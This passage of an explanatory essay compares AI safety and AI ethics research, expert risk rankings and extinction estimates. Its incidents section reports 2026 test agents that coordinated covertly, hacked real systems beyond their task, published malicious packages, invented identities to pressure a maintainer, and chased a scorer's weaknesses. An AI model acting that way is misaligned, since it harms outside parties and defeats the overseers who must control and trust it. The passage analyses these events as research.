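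The lists show which risks authors mention together, but not whether safety and ethics researchers work together. Roytburg and Miller studied this in December 2025 by looking at co-authorship. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to discard papers mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

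Roytburg and Miller classified a paper as pure safety if all its keywords came from the safety list, pure ethics if all came from the ethics list, and mixed if it had keywords from both. They classified each author the same way, using all of that author's papers together. Only 9.5 percent of papers were mixed, but 51 percent of authors with two or more papers were.

The rule explains much of the gap, because a single keyword from the other list in one paper makes an author mixed, and people who write more papers have more chances to use one. "Jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) is a safety keyword and "hate speech" is an ethics keyword, so a paper about jailbreaks that produce hate speech is mixed. If every paper had a 9.5 percent chance of being mixed, an author with five papers would have about a 39 percent chance of having at least one mixed paper. Someone who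 wrote one pure safety paper and one pure ethics paper would also be mixed. The mixed group therefore includes both people who combine the fields and people who once used a keyword from the other list.

The study's main result is that 83.1 percent of co-authorship links stay within a group. Roytburg and Miller describe these as links between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. That can't be quite right, because a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together. Its keywords would have made at least one of them a mixed author. Links between the two groups must therefore involve mixed authors whom the analysis assigned to one side.

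The other figures support this reading. Safety authors have 73.5 percent of their links within their own group, and ethics authors have 68.2 percent within theirs. For every link between the groups, there are therefore about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics. That puts 4.9 of every 5.9 links, or 83.1 percent, inside one group or the other, which leaves no links for a third group of mixed authors. The result is better understood as a tendency to write with people who lean the same way, and it is compatible with half of the more productive authors having worked on both subjects.

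The figure is still well above the roughly 50 percent expected if these researchers chose co-authors without regard to field. But the method exaggerates the gap, because co-authors get their labels partly from the papers they share. Two people who have only written together always get the same label. Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random to check that the separation wasn't due to chance, but shuffling doesn't correct for the effect of shared papers on the labels.

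Their abstract also says that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between the fields, but in the detailed results the figure is for authors. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, the figure was still 86.4 percent. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few prolific people connect many others, rather than from the split between safety and ethics.

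The distance between the groups is also modest. Chains of at most five co-author links connect 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels are shuffled. The figure for pairs of ethics researchers is only 15 percent, so ethics researchers are scattered and, on this measure, slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

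Keywords provide weak support for finer conclusions. In a test on 225 papers, the lists had false-positive rates of 41 percent for safety and 56 percent for ethics, meaning that they often matched papers that didn't belong. Roytburg and Miller therefore added the language model to remove irrelevant papers, and two human checkers agreed with more than 90 percent of its decisions in a sample of 120. But the keywords still determined whether each remaining paper counted as safety or ethics.

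### Four ways of dealing with the other field

Coauthorship doesn't show whether researchers discuss what divides their fields, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined the content of papers. Their study first appeared in March 2026, and the figures here come from a later revision. It covers 3,555 papers, about half from AI ethics and half from AI safety. The ethics half consists of everything published at the FAccT and AIES conferences since 2018. AI safety has no comparable conferences, so the safety half combines an earlier dataset with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints.

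A language model, GPT-6 Luna, gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. Engagement measures how seriously the paper discusses the other field's positions. Integration measures how far it brings the concerns of both fields into one framework. A score of 3 or 4 counts as high, which gives four combinations:

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers | Papers |
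|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% | 32 |

The total leaves out 19 papers whose full text wasn't online. Of the rest, 95.4 percent count as disengaged. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the scores don't show whether a lack of engagement was deliberate. A paper that proves a theorem about fairness, for example, has little reason to discuss deceptive AI. About a fifth of all the ethics papers and a third of the safety papers mention the other field only in passing, so they still count as disengaged.

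Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, while safety papers are about twice as likely to place the two sets of concerns side by side. The contrast is statistically significant, but only 26 ethics papers and six safety papers were confrontational. The category's name is also too harsh for some of the papers in it. For example, Raji and colleagues' paper on AI that doesn't work drew on hundreds of recorded failures and was not just an attempt to discredit anyone.

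The classification depends heavily on the language model's judgment. To check it, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh themselves scored 172 papers that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes and 100 randomly chosen disengaged ones. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's explanations wherever they disagreed with it, and changed their own scores if the explanation persuaded them. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but by then their scores were no longer independent of the model's.

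Mistakes among the papers classed as disengaged matter most, because there are so many of these papers. If the model had wrongly classed just 2 percent of them as disengaged, about 67 papers would belong in other modes, more than the 59 it classed as bridging. A sample of 100 is too small to rule out that error rate. The broad finding would still hold, since disengagement would exceed 90 percent, but the differences between the rare modes might not.

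### Shared and separate risks

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also compared the risks that the two fields study. One of them labeled every paper by hand from its title and abstract, and no second person labeled the papers independently for comparison.

Some subjects appear almost only in ethics papers, including racial disparity, facial recognition, algorithmic management of workers, data collection without consent, and automated decisions that people can't appeal. Others are found almost entirely in safety papers, such as catastrophic risks, agents that tamper with their own reward signals, AI that repeatedly improves itself, and models whose written reasoning doesn't reflect how they reached an answer.

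They found seven areas of overlap:

- systems that people can't interpret or explain;
- badly specified requirements;
- unreliable benchmarks and results that others can't reproduce;
- weak governance;
- a lack of openness about training data;
- changes in data after training;
- malicious use.

Even here, safety and ethics researchers tend to ask different questions. Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic system trained on patients in another country. A safety researcher would probably ask how much its accuracy drops, and an ethics researcher whether it drops more for some groups of patients. The safety researcher could miss failures in a small minority of patients if average accuracy held steady, and the ethics researcher could miss a dangerous drop that affected all groups equally.

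The fields engage with each other most directly on human values. About 30 percent of both bridging and confrontational papers cover moral reasoning as a remedy, compared with 10 percent of disengaged papers. In bridging papers, researchers might use a safety technique, such as training a model on people's preferences, to address the ethical question of whose preferences should count. In confrontational papers, they may doubt that conflicting values can be combined into one target.

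Technical work on robustness, by contrast, rarely connects the two fields. About 20 percent of disengaged papers address resistance to attacks and similar failures, but none of the 59 bridging or 32 confrontational papers do. Only six of the 163 papers in the rare modes discuss failures involving several AI systems, although researchers in both fields have reason to care about them. Agents that are safe individually could collude, and agents built from the same components could all fail at once.

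Researchers rarely dispute openly whether a risk or remedy deserves attention. Another language model recorded the positions on particular risks and remedies in these 163 papers. Of the 1,254 positions, 71 percent were endorsements, 26 percent were acceptances with conditions, and only about 1 percent were rejections. Nobody checked these labels independently, but they suggest that most researchers who engage with the other field argue about emphasis and conditions rather than deny its concerns.

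### How far the two studies agree

Both studies find two literatures with overlapping subjects and little joint work, but their percentages measure different things. A researcher could publish a paper on biased hiring one year and a paper on jailbreaking the next, without comparing the fields in either. Roytburg and Miller would call the researcher mixed, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would call both papers disengaged. Half of the more productive authors can therefore publish in both fields even if fewer than one paper in 20 discusses how they relate.

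The agreement between the two studies is also only partly independent, because both took papers from the same two conferences, FAccT and AIES. These conferences supplied 1,349 of Roytburg and Miller's papers and all of the ethics papers in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study. The safety samples differ more, because only Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included preprints.

Neither study can show whether the separation does harm. Specialists in every field write mostly with one another, and a researcher who spends ten years on facial recognition may accomplish more than one who splits that time between facial recognition and superintelligence. The case for more joint work is strongest where a problem needs both kinds of expertise, as with the hospital's diagnostic system.

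Both studies may also undercount existing work. Roytburg and Miller left out journals and industry reports. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh set aside "sociotechnical AI safety", which brings social science into safety research and is where the two fields are likely to overlap.

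## How experts rank the risks when asked to compare them

Researchers can estimate which risks in the MIT repository are likely to do the most damage by asking experts to rate them all on the same scale. The ratings are opinions about the future, and nobody can check most of them yet.

One way to collect such opinions is the Delphi method. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously and explain their answers. They then see everyone's ratings and explanations, and can revise their answers in another round. Because nobody knows who wrote what, a famous professor's view should carry no more weight than anyone else's. The rounds also clear up disagreements that arose only because people understood a question differently. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, since a persuasive comment can mislead many people.

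### A panel of 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used this method to compare the repository's 24 types of risk. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025, which 214 of the experts completed. Nearly all had worked on AI risk for at least two years. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts included professors, government policymakers, risk managers from financial companies, and staff of the Korean and British AI safety institutes.

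For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which organizations and governments add no new measures against AI risks, and once for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second description brief, so experts may have imagined different policies.

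Harm counted as catastrophic if it met any of ten criteria, including more than 1 million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, power failures across several countries, or a total surveillance state. The research group MIT FutureTech, which ran the study with the University of Queensland, told experts to use the highest level that applied, so a risk that caused $100 billion in losses but no deaths would count as catastrophic.

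Taken literally, this scale equates one death with a loss of $100,000. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some risks already do more damage than that every year.

### The highest-rated risks

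Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. These five had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% confidence interval | Chance with mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
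| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "False information" covers only what AI systems produce inadvertently, because deliberate disinformation is a separate risk on the list.

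The order of these five means little because their average severities differ by at most 0.05 points, and even the confidence intervals for dangerous capabilities and false information overlap slightly.

Experts expected mitigation to lower the severity of every risk, but they still gave five risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. These were dangerous capabilities (12 percent), weapons and cyberattacks (12 percent), environmental harm (12 percent), power centralization (11 percent), and inequality and unemployment (11 percent). The estimate for competitive dynamics fell by almost 10 points, to well below those five. Saeri and colleagues say a large fall could mean that experts found a risk easier to reduce, or only that its estimate started higher. Starting estimates can't explain all the differences, because power centralization started higher than competitive dynamics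 and fell less. One expert thought power centralization would persist because the companies that develop AI are also best placed to profit from it.

Different experts rated different risks, which weakens the ranking. They gave severity ratings only in areas they said they knew, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. Only 34 claimed expertise in environmental harm, compared with 84 for weapons and cyberattacks. If people who study AI's energy use worry about it more than other experts do, environmental harm will rank higher than it would if everyone had rated every risk.

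The panel as a whole may also have been unusually worried, since people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk probably take the subject seriously. About 79 percent of its members came from Europe or North America. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, a co-author of the study, told Burnham, "We're not saying these things are definitely going to happen."

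### Where misalignment and discrimination rank

Misalignment was not among the five risks with the highest average severity, but experts gave it about a 17 percent chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. That was higher than their estimate for false information and about the same as their estimate for competitive dynamics. With mitigation, their estimate for misalignment fell to 9 percent.

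Discrimination was also outside the top five, and it wasn't one of the five risks that stayed above 10 percent with mitigation. Since all 24 risks kept at least a 5 percent chance, discrimination must have ended up between 5 and 10 percent, at most about four percentage points from misalignment. That gap is surprisingly small, given that discrimination already affects job applicants and many people associate misalignment with extinction.

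The scale partly explains discrimination's catastrophic score, because it counts systemic oppression around the world as catastrophic. Financial losses from many small injustices can also add up. One expert thought pragmatic measures would struggle to keep losses from biased AI below $20 billion a year, which would total $100 billion over five years. If experts counted losses this way, some of the catastrophic score reflects millions of unfair decisions about jobs, loans and insurance rather than a sudden disaster.

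Two risks can also have similar average severity but very different chances of catastrophe. Another expert gave discrimination a 70 percent chance of substantial harm, a 30 percent chance of severe harm, and no chance of catastrophe, for an average of 3.3. If someone gave misalignment a 43 percent chance of catastrophe and a 57 percent chance of minor harm, the average would be almost the same. An agency that wants to prevent disasters should therefore look at the chance of catastrophe rather than the average.

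The experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, especially for risks with no past cases, such as misalignment. One doubted that AI tools could form their own goals yet, except perhaps in private testing. Another expected that by 2030 AI would reliably complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, which would let a misaligned system carry out sustained cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They answered before AI agents broke into real companies' systems in 2026, and those incidents might have changed some of the ratings.

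The separate entry for misalignment also understates how much it worried the panel, because the definition of dangerous capabilities, the risk with the highest chance of catastrophe, includes harm caused by misaligned systems.

### What worried the experts most

Saeri and colleagues also showed all 272 experts the full list of risks and let them choose up to three that concerned them most over the next five years. This avoids having different people rate different risks, though it doesn't show how large or likely they thought each harm would be.

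Experts most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 percent), followed by power centralization (23.5 percent), disinformation and influence (22.1 percent), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared view of reality (21.6 percent each). If every expert had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5 percent, so the leading concern was only about twice as popular as chance would predict. The trade publication PPC Land reports 18 percent for misalignment, but it also misidentifies the leading concern as fraud, so its figure may be wrong.

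Weapons, power centralization and dangerous capabilities were in the top five on both measures. Competitive dynamics and false information were in the top five only for severity. Racing between companies may be easy to overlook because it causes harm through other risks. Slattery called it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks."

The largest reported difference was for overreliance on AI, which ranked eighth as a concern but 20th for severity. This risk includes people who become emotionally dependent on chatbots or trust them in a medical emergency. Saeri and colleagues suggest experts may have chosen prominent risks from outside their own fields, or cared about harms the severity scale didn't capture well. The second explanation seems plausible for overreliance, since a scale based on deaths, money and rights doesn't obviously measure loneliness or weaker friendships.

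### Why the percentages can't be added

Adding the 24 percentages does not give the overall chance of an AI catastrophe, because the sum counts a catastrophe more than once if it belongs to several categories. The 18 risks with at least a 10 percent chance would alone add up to at least 180 percent, which is impossible.

Suppose one risk has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and another has a 15 percent chance. The chance that at least one of them does so depends on how much they overlap:

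- If they never cause a catastrophe together, it is 20 + 15 = 35 percent.
- If the less likely catastrophe happens only when the other does, it is 20 percent.
- If they are independent, the chance of avoiding both is 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68, so the chance of at least one is 32 percent.

The same reasoning gives a very wide range for the chance of at least one catastrophe across the whole study. If 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 percent chance, it would be about 85 percent. If the catastrophes overlapped as much as possible, it would equal the chance of the most likely risk, 21.5 percent.

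These risks overlap, so independence is a poor assumption. If an AI system helped a terrorist design a pathogen, the attack would fit under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and a race between developers might have put the system on the market too early. The attack would then count toward three of the five highest-rated risks. Saeri and colleagues say that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated and that they did not assess the chance that at least one would occur. A newspaper that reported an 85 percent chance of catastrophe would be relying on an assumption of independence that the experts never made.

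### Estimates of extinction

The Delphi study didn't ask for the chance of extinction, but several other projects have asked about extinction or something close to it. The answers range from less than 1 percent to more than 50 percent.

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The tournament rewarded its 169 participants for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Some were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war and biology, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster at 1 percent.

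Saeri and colleagues cite a tournament estimate of roughly 3 percent for the chance that AI alone causes human extinction this century. This must be the experts' estimate, because it is three times the superforecasters' figure for extinction from all causes combined.

A 2023 survey of AI researchers used a broader definition, asking for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent across 1,321 answers. The mean is much higher because a minority of researchers gave very large numbers. Another question asked how likely an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, would be if AI came to outperform humans at every task. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the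 Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), 38 percent of respondents gave this at least a 10 percent chance.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists higher personal estimates that several current and former researchers at leading AI companies gave in 2026. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 percent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These people know the technology well, but they chose to speak out, so their estimates are weak evidence of what a typical researcher thinks.

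The newest comparison, from November 2026, surveyed language models instead of people. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes how 241 models from 33 developers answered the question from the 2023 survey. Language models learn from human writing, which includes a great deal of debate about AI and extinction, so their answers may partly repeat human opinions and are weak evidence about the risk itself.

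### How the threshold, horizon and panel change the numbers

The table shows how much the questions differ. The tournament counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than 10 percent of humanity within five years.

| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi panel, 2025 | Dangerous capabilities cause over 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
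| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2030 | 0.01% (median) |
| | | 2100 | 2.13% (median) |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2030 | 0.35% (median) |
| | | 2100 | 12% (median) |
| | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | About 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) |
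| Harvard audience, 2026 | Nearly the same | None | 50.5% (mean) |

Experts' estimates depend on how much harm the question specifies. The tournament's experts thought AI was about a quarter as likely to cause human extinction by 2100 as to kill more than 10 percent of humanity. The Delphi study's threshold was far lower than 10 percent of humanity, which is about 800 million people. The lower threshold explains much of the difference between the study's estimate of 21.5 percent and the tournament's estimates of less than 1 percent for 2030.

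The deadline matters at least as much. In the tournament, the experts' estimate was about 34 times as high for 2100 as for 2030, and the superforecasters' was more than 200 times as high. Someone could therefore think an AI catastrophe on that scale is very unlikely by 2030 and still consider it one of the century's greatest dangers.

The estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. The experts' estimate for 2100 was nearly six times the superforecasters'. The Harvard audience, who had chosen to attend a book talk on AI risk, gave an average of 50.5 percent before the talk, about three times the AI researchers' average. The wording of the question and two more years of AI progress may also have raised the audience's answers.

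It isn't clear which group deserves more trust. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared forecasts on 38 questions with what had happened by mid-2025, and found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. This removes one reason to prefer the superforecasters' low estimates, but accuracy over three years is limited evidence of accuracy over 78. Both groups made their forecasts before the release of ChatGPT, so their estimates are a poor guide to what they would say now.

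Among the AI researchers, the mean was more than three times the median of the same answers. The Delphi study reports means and the tournament reports medians, so part of the gap between their results may come from the choice of average.

The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* uses one panel for several of these comparisons. AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimate the chance that AI will directly kill more than 10 percent of humanity and the chance of a smaller AI disaster. They answer many of the questions separately for different rates of AI progress, which makes it easier to tell whether two people disagree about how fast AI will improve or about how dangerous it would be.

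### Whether the rankings support a separate category

The Delphi ranking can't show whether experts consider existential risk or bias more important. Its highest level of harm includes both a $100 billion loss and an "existential threat to humanity". The 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities could come almost entirely from expensive cyberattacks, or it could include a substantial chance of extinction. The ranking also excludes any disaster that experts expect after the 2030 deadline.

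The study gives some support for addressing the risks together. For nearly all 24 risks, the experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to the governments, regulators and standards bodies that oversee them. They considered AI users and the wider public the most vulnerable. The same regulator may have to deal with the same company over both discrimination and misalignment, so it would make little sense for separate agencies to handle these risks without communicating.

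The tournament's experts thought an AI catastrophe was much more likely to leave survivors than to kill everyone, which is a reason to estimate extinction separately. Food reserves and backup power could save many lives in a survivable catastrophe but would be useless against extinction. A government that knew only the combined probability might spend too much on recovery and too little on prevention.

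These estimates therefore support treating extinction as a separate outcome, but they don't show that its causes differ from those of other harms. To rank the 24 risks by how much each contributes to extinction, a panel would have to estimate the chance that each one causes it by a date well after 2030.

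## What recorded incidents show about the categories

Expert ratings are mostly forecasts, but some AI harms have already happened, and investigators have documented a few in detail. If the categories separate real events, a reader should be able to tell which category an incident belongs to. This can be hard, as it is for two cases of discrimination and a series of break-ins by AI agents in 2026.

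### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands pays working parents part of the cost of childcare. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model trained on past cases to score applications by how likely they were to contain errors or fraud. The score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials received no explanation of why an application had scored high.

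A review could ruin a family because the tax authority interpreted the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit for even a small mistake, such as a missing signature. Many owed tens of thousands of euros, and officials refused a payment plan to parents they decided had acted deliberately. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice", and Mark Rutte's government resigned the next month. The Dutch data protection authority later ruled that the tax authority's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory, and fined it €2.75 million.

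Most schemes would file this scandal under discrimination, which describes how the model selected families but not why the damage was so great. Officials made the final decisions, courts upheld the repayment rule for years, and a human fraud team pursued some families without the model's help, so Brauner and Chan's summary, that AI replaced human judgment, is too simple. Many families would have lost their savings even without the model, but if the repayment rule hadn't existed, a wrongly flagged family might have faced only extra paperwork. The scandal was also an organizational failure, and much of it was the kind of negligence that fits neither misuse nor accident.

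### A health algorithm that used cost as a measure of need

Many US hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for programs that offer extra nursing and easier appointments. In a 2019 study in *Science*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined one widely used algorithm, using data from about 6,000 Black patients and 43,500 white patients at a large hospital. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost and used the prediction to measure how much help the patient needed. It did not use race, unlike the Dutch model, which used nationality.

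The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But hospitals spent roughly $1,800 less a year on a Black patient than on an equally sick white patient, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. Among patients who scored just high enough to qualify automatically, Black patients had about 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Black patients made up 17.7 percent of those who qualified automatically, and Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the share would have been 46.5 percent if equally sick patients had had equal access.

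A safety researcher would call this a wrongly specified goal. The designers wanted to find the patients who needed the most help, but they built the algorithm to predict cost, which it did well. Predicting cost more accurately would not have fixed the problem. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the disparity in illness by 84 percent.

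An ethics researcher would ask why cost was such a misleading measure of need for Black patients in particular. Poverty makes it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work, and some doctors treat Black patients differently. The algorithm's scores reflected the results of this unequal treatment, so they underestimated how much help Black patients needed and added to the injustice. Changing what the algorithm predicts improves the scores, but it doesn't fix the unequal treatment or explain why hospitals relied on the product without checking how it affected different groups.

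Both explanations are correct, because the harm depended on both causes. Predicted cost would not have put Black patients at this disadvantage if hospitals had spent equally on equally sick patients, and the unequal spending would have mattered much less if the designers had chosen a better measure of illness. Classifying the case under a single cause leaves out one of the remedies.

### Break-ins by AI agents during tests

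The AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 were also pursuing the wrong target. All of them were taking cybersecurity tests that required them to find a hidden piece of data by exploiting software weaknesses. The testers had switched off some of the safeguards that the public versions of the models have, to measure what the models could do.

OpenAI meant its agents to work offline and separately. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators, from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how an automated scorer would judge their answers. Many had tasks they could not solve as intended,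 and they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' results. It also describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorized code on a real company's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Some other agents refused to take part because they judged the attack unethical.

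In four incidents at Anthropic, Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but an error in the test setup had connected them. They reacted differently to signs that their surroundings were real. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped after identifying its target as real, although it usually continued when Anthropic reran parts of the test. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation while publishing a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed.

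The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access during a test. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions outside the test's scope, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

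### Cyberattack, accident, organizational failure or loss of control

Four labels fit these events to different degrees.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Yes, by hundreds of agents together | Yes, by agents working alone | Attempted, but the most serious attempts failed |
| Accident | In part; the agents got around barriers | Yes; a setup error gave them internet access | In part; the access was deliberate but the attacks were unexpected |
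| Organizational failure | Yes; staff missed early warnings | Yes; the tests weren't isolated as intended | Yes; nobody was monitoring the test live |
| Partial loss of control | The strongest case | A weaker case; each agent stuck to its assigned task | Brief; staff ended all runs within an hour of the alert |
| Investigators' description | Misaligned actions and a "warning shot" | First an operational failure, later misalignment | First a security incident, later also an alignment failure |

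"Cyberattack" describes what the agents did but is misleading about the cause, because risk lists usually place cyberattacks under malicious use, where a human attacker intends harm. Here a company was running a test. The testers had asked for hacking, but nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets.

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions involved. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Her point applies to systems that people built and equipped to find security weaknesses. But AISI reported that in some runs an agent exceeded its instructions even though it had what it needed to solve the task as intended, so a difficult or badly designed test can't explain all of the behavior.

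The evidence of organizational failure is strong in all three cases. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, and the staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation. A month earlier, a different team had seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together different failures, which had a lack of monitoring in common.

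None of the cases was a full loss of control, in which people would have no clear way to regain it, though OpenAI's came closest. In early July, its engineers rebuilt the system that the agents had been using to communicate, which erased their messages, but within days the agents had found another way to use it. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until July 20. But the engineers hadn't understood what the agents were using the system for, so their finding a way around the rebuild isn't evidence that they could have resisted a determined shutdown. OpenAI wrote that the incident showed "the possibility of loss-of-control incidents", which is a weaker claim than calling it one.

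Anthropic changed how it described its incidents as it learned more. In July it called them closer to operational failures, and TechSpot quotes it as admitting a "failure of operational security". It had then largely accepted the models' statements that they believed they were in a simulation. It later reran parts of the tests with clearer signs that the systems were real. Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the incidents reflected two forms of misalignment, recklessness and reasoning biased toward continuing the task.

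AISI's account changed in a similar way. In its August report, AISI emphasized that no agent had escaped its test environment, since AISI had allowed the internet access. In October, AISI (2026) described failures of alignment as "an additional dimension" of the incident. The change followed experiments in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

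Neither organization withdrew its earlier explanation. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents, and AISI has tightened its controls on internet access. As with the health algorithm, more than one cause was necessary, and each needs its own remedy. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. Better training may therefore help, but isolation would still be essential at a 30 percent rate.

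OpenAI also found that during training it had sometimes rewarded agents for completing tasks by unauthorized means, which may have encouraged similar behavior in the cybersecurity tests. As with the health algorithm, developers optimized for a measure that differed from what they wanted. This gives some support to the argument that present harms and loss of control share causes.

The investigations had limits. OpenAI and the outside investigators agreed on seven questions, which didn't include how the behavior arose in training or how well the company's safeguards worked. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyze, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol. They found errors in its analysis and couldn't rule out that it had misled them, a serious concern because the same model had taken part in the attack.

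### Incident databases, Reddit posts and news coverage

Detailed investigations are rare, so researchers also collect shorter reports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, uses language models to find incidents in international news and has recorded more than 17,000. The AI Incident Database, which relies on people to submit reports, has more than 1,600. Both figures come from *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). The totals differ tenfold because the two projects collect cases differently, so neither measures how often AI causes harm. A single entry can also cover either one fake video or a scandal affecting tens of thousands of families.

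Databases built on news reports miss much of the harm that journalists never hear about, so Rowe and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, studied Reddit posts instead. They used a language model to search 5.7 million posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found about 575,000 that described harm from AI or distress about it. The model then grouped these posts into 12 categories with 47 subcategories, without starting from an existing list.

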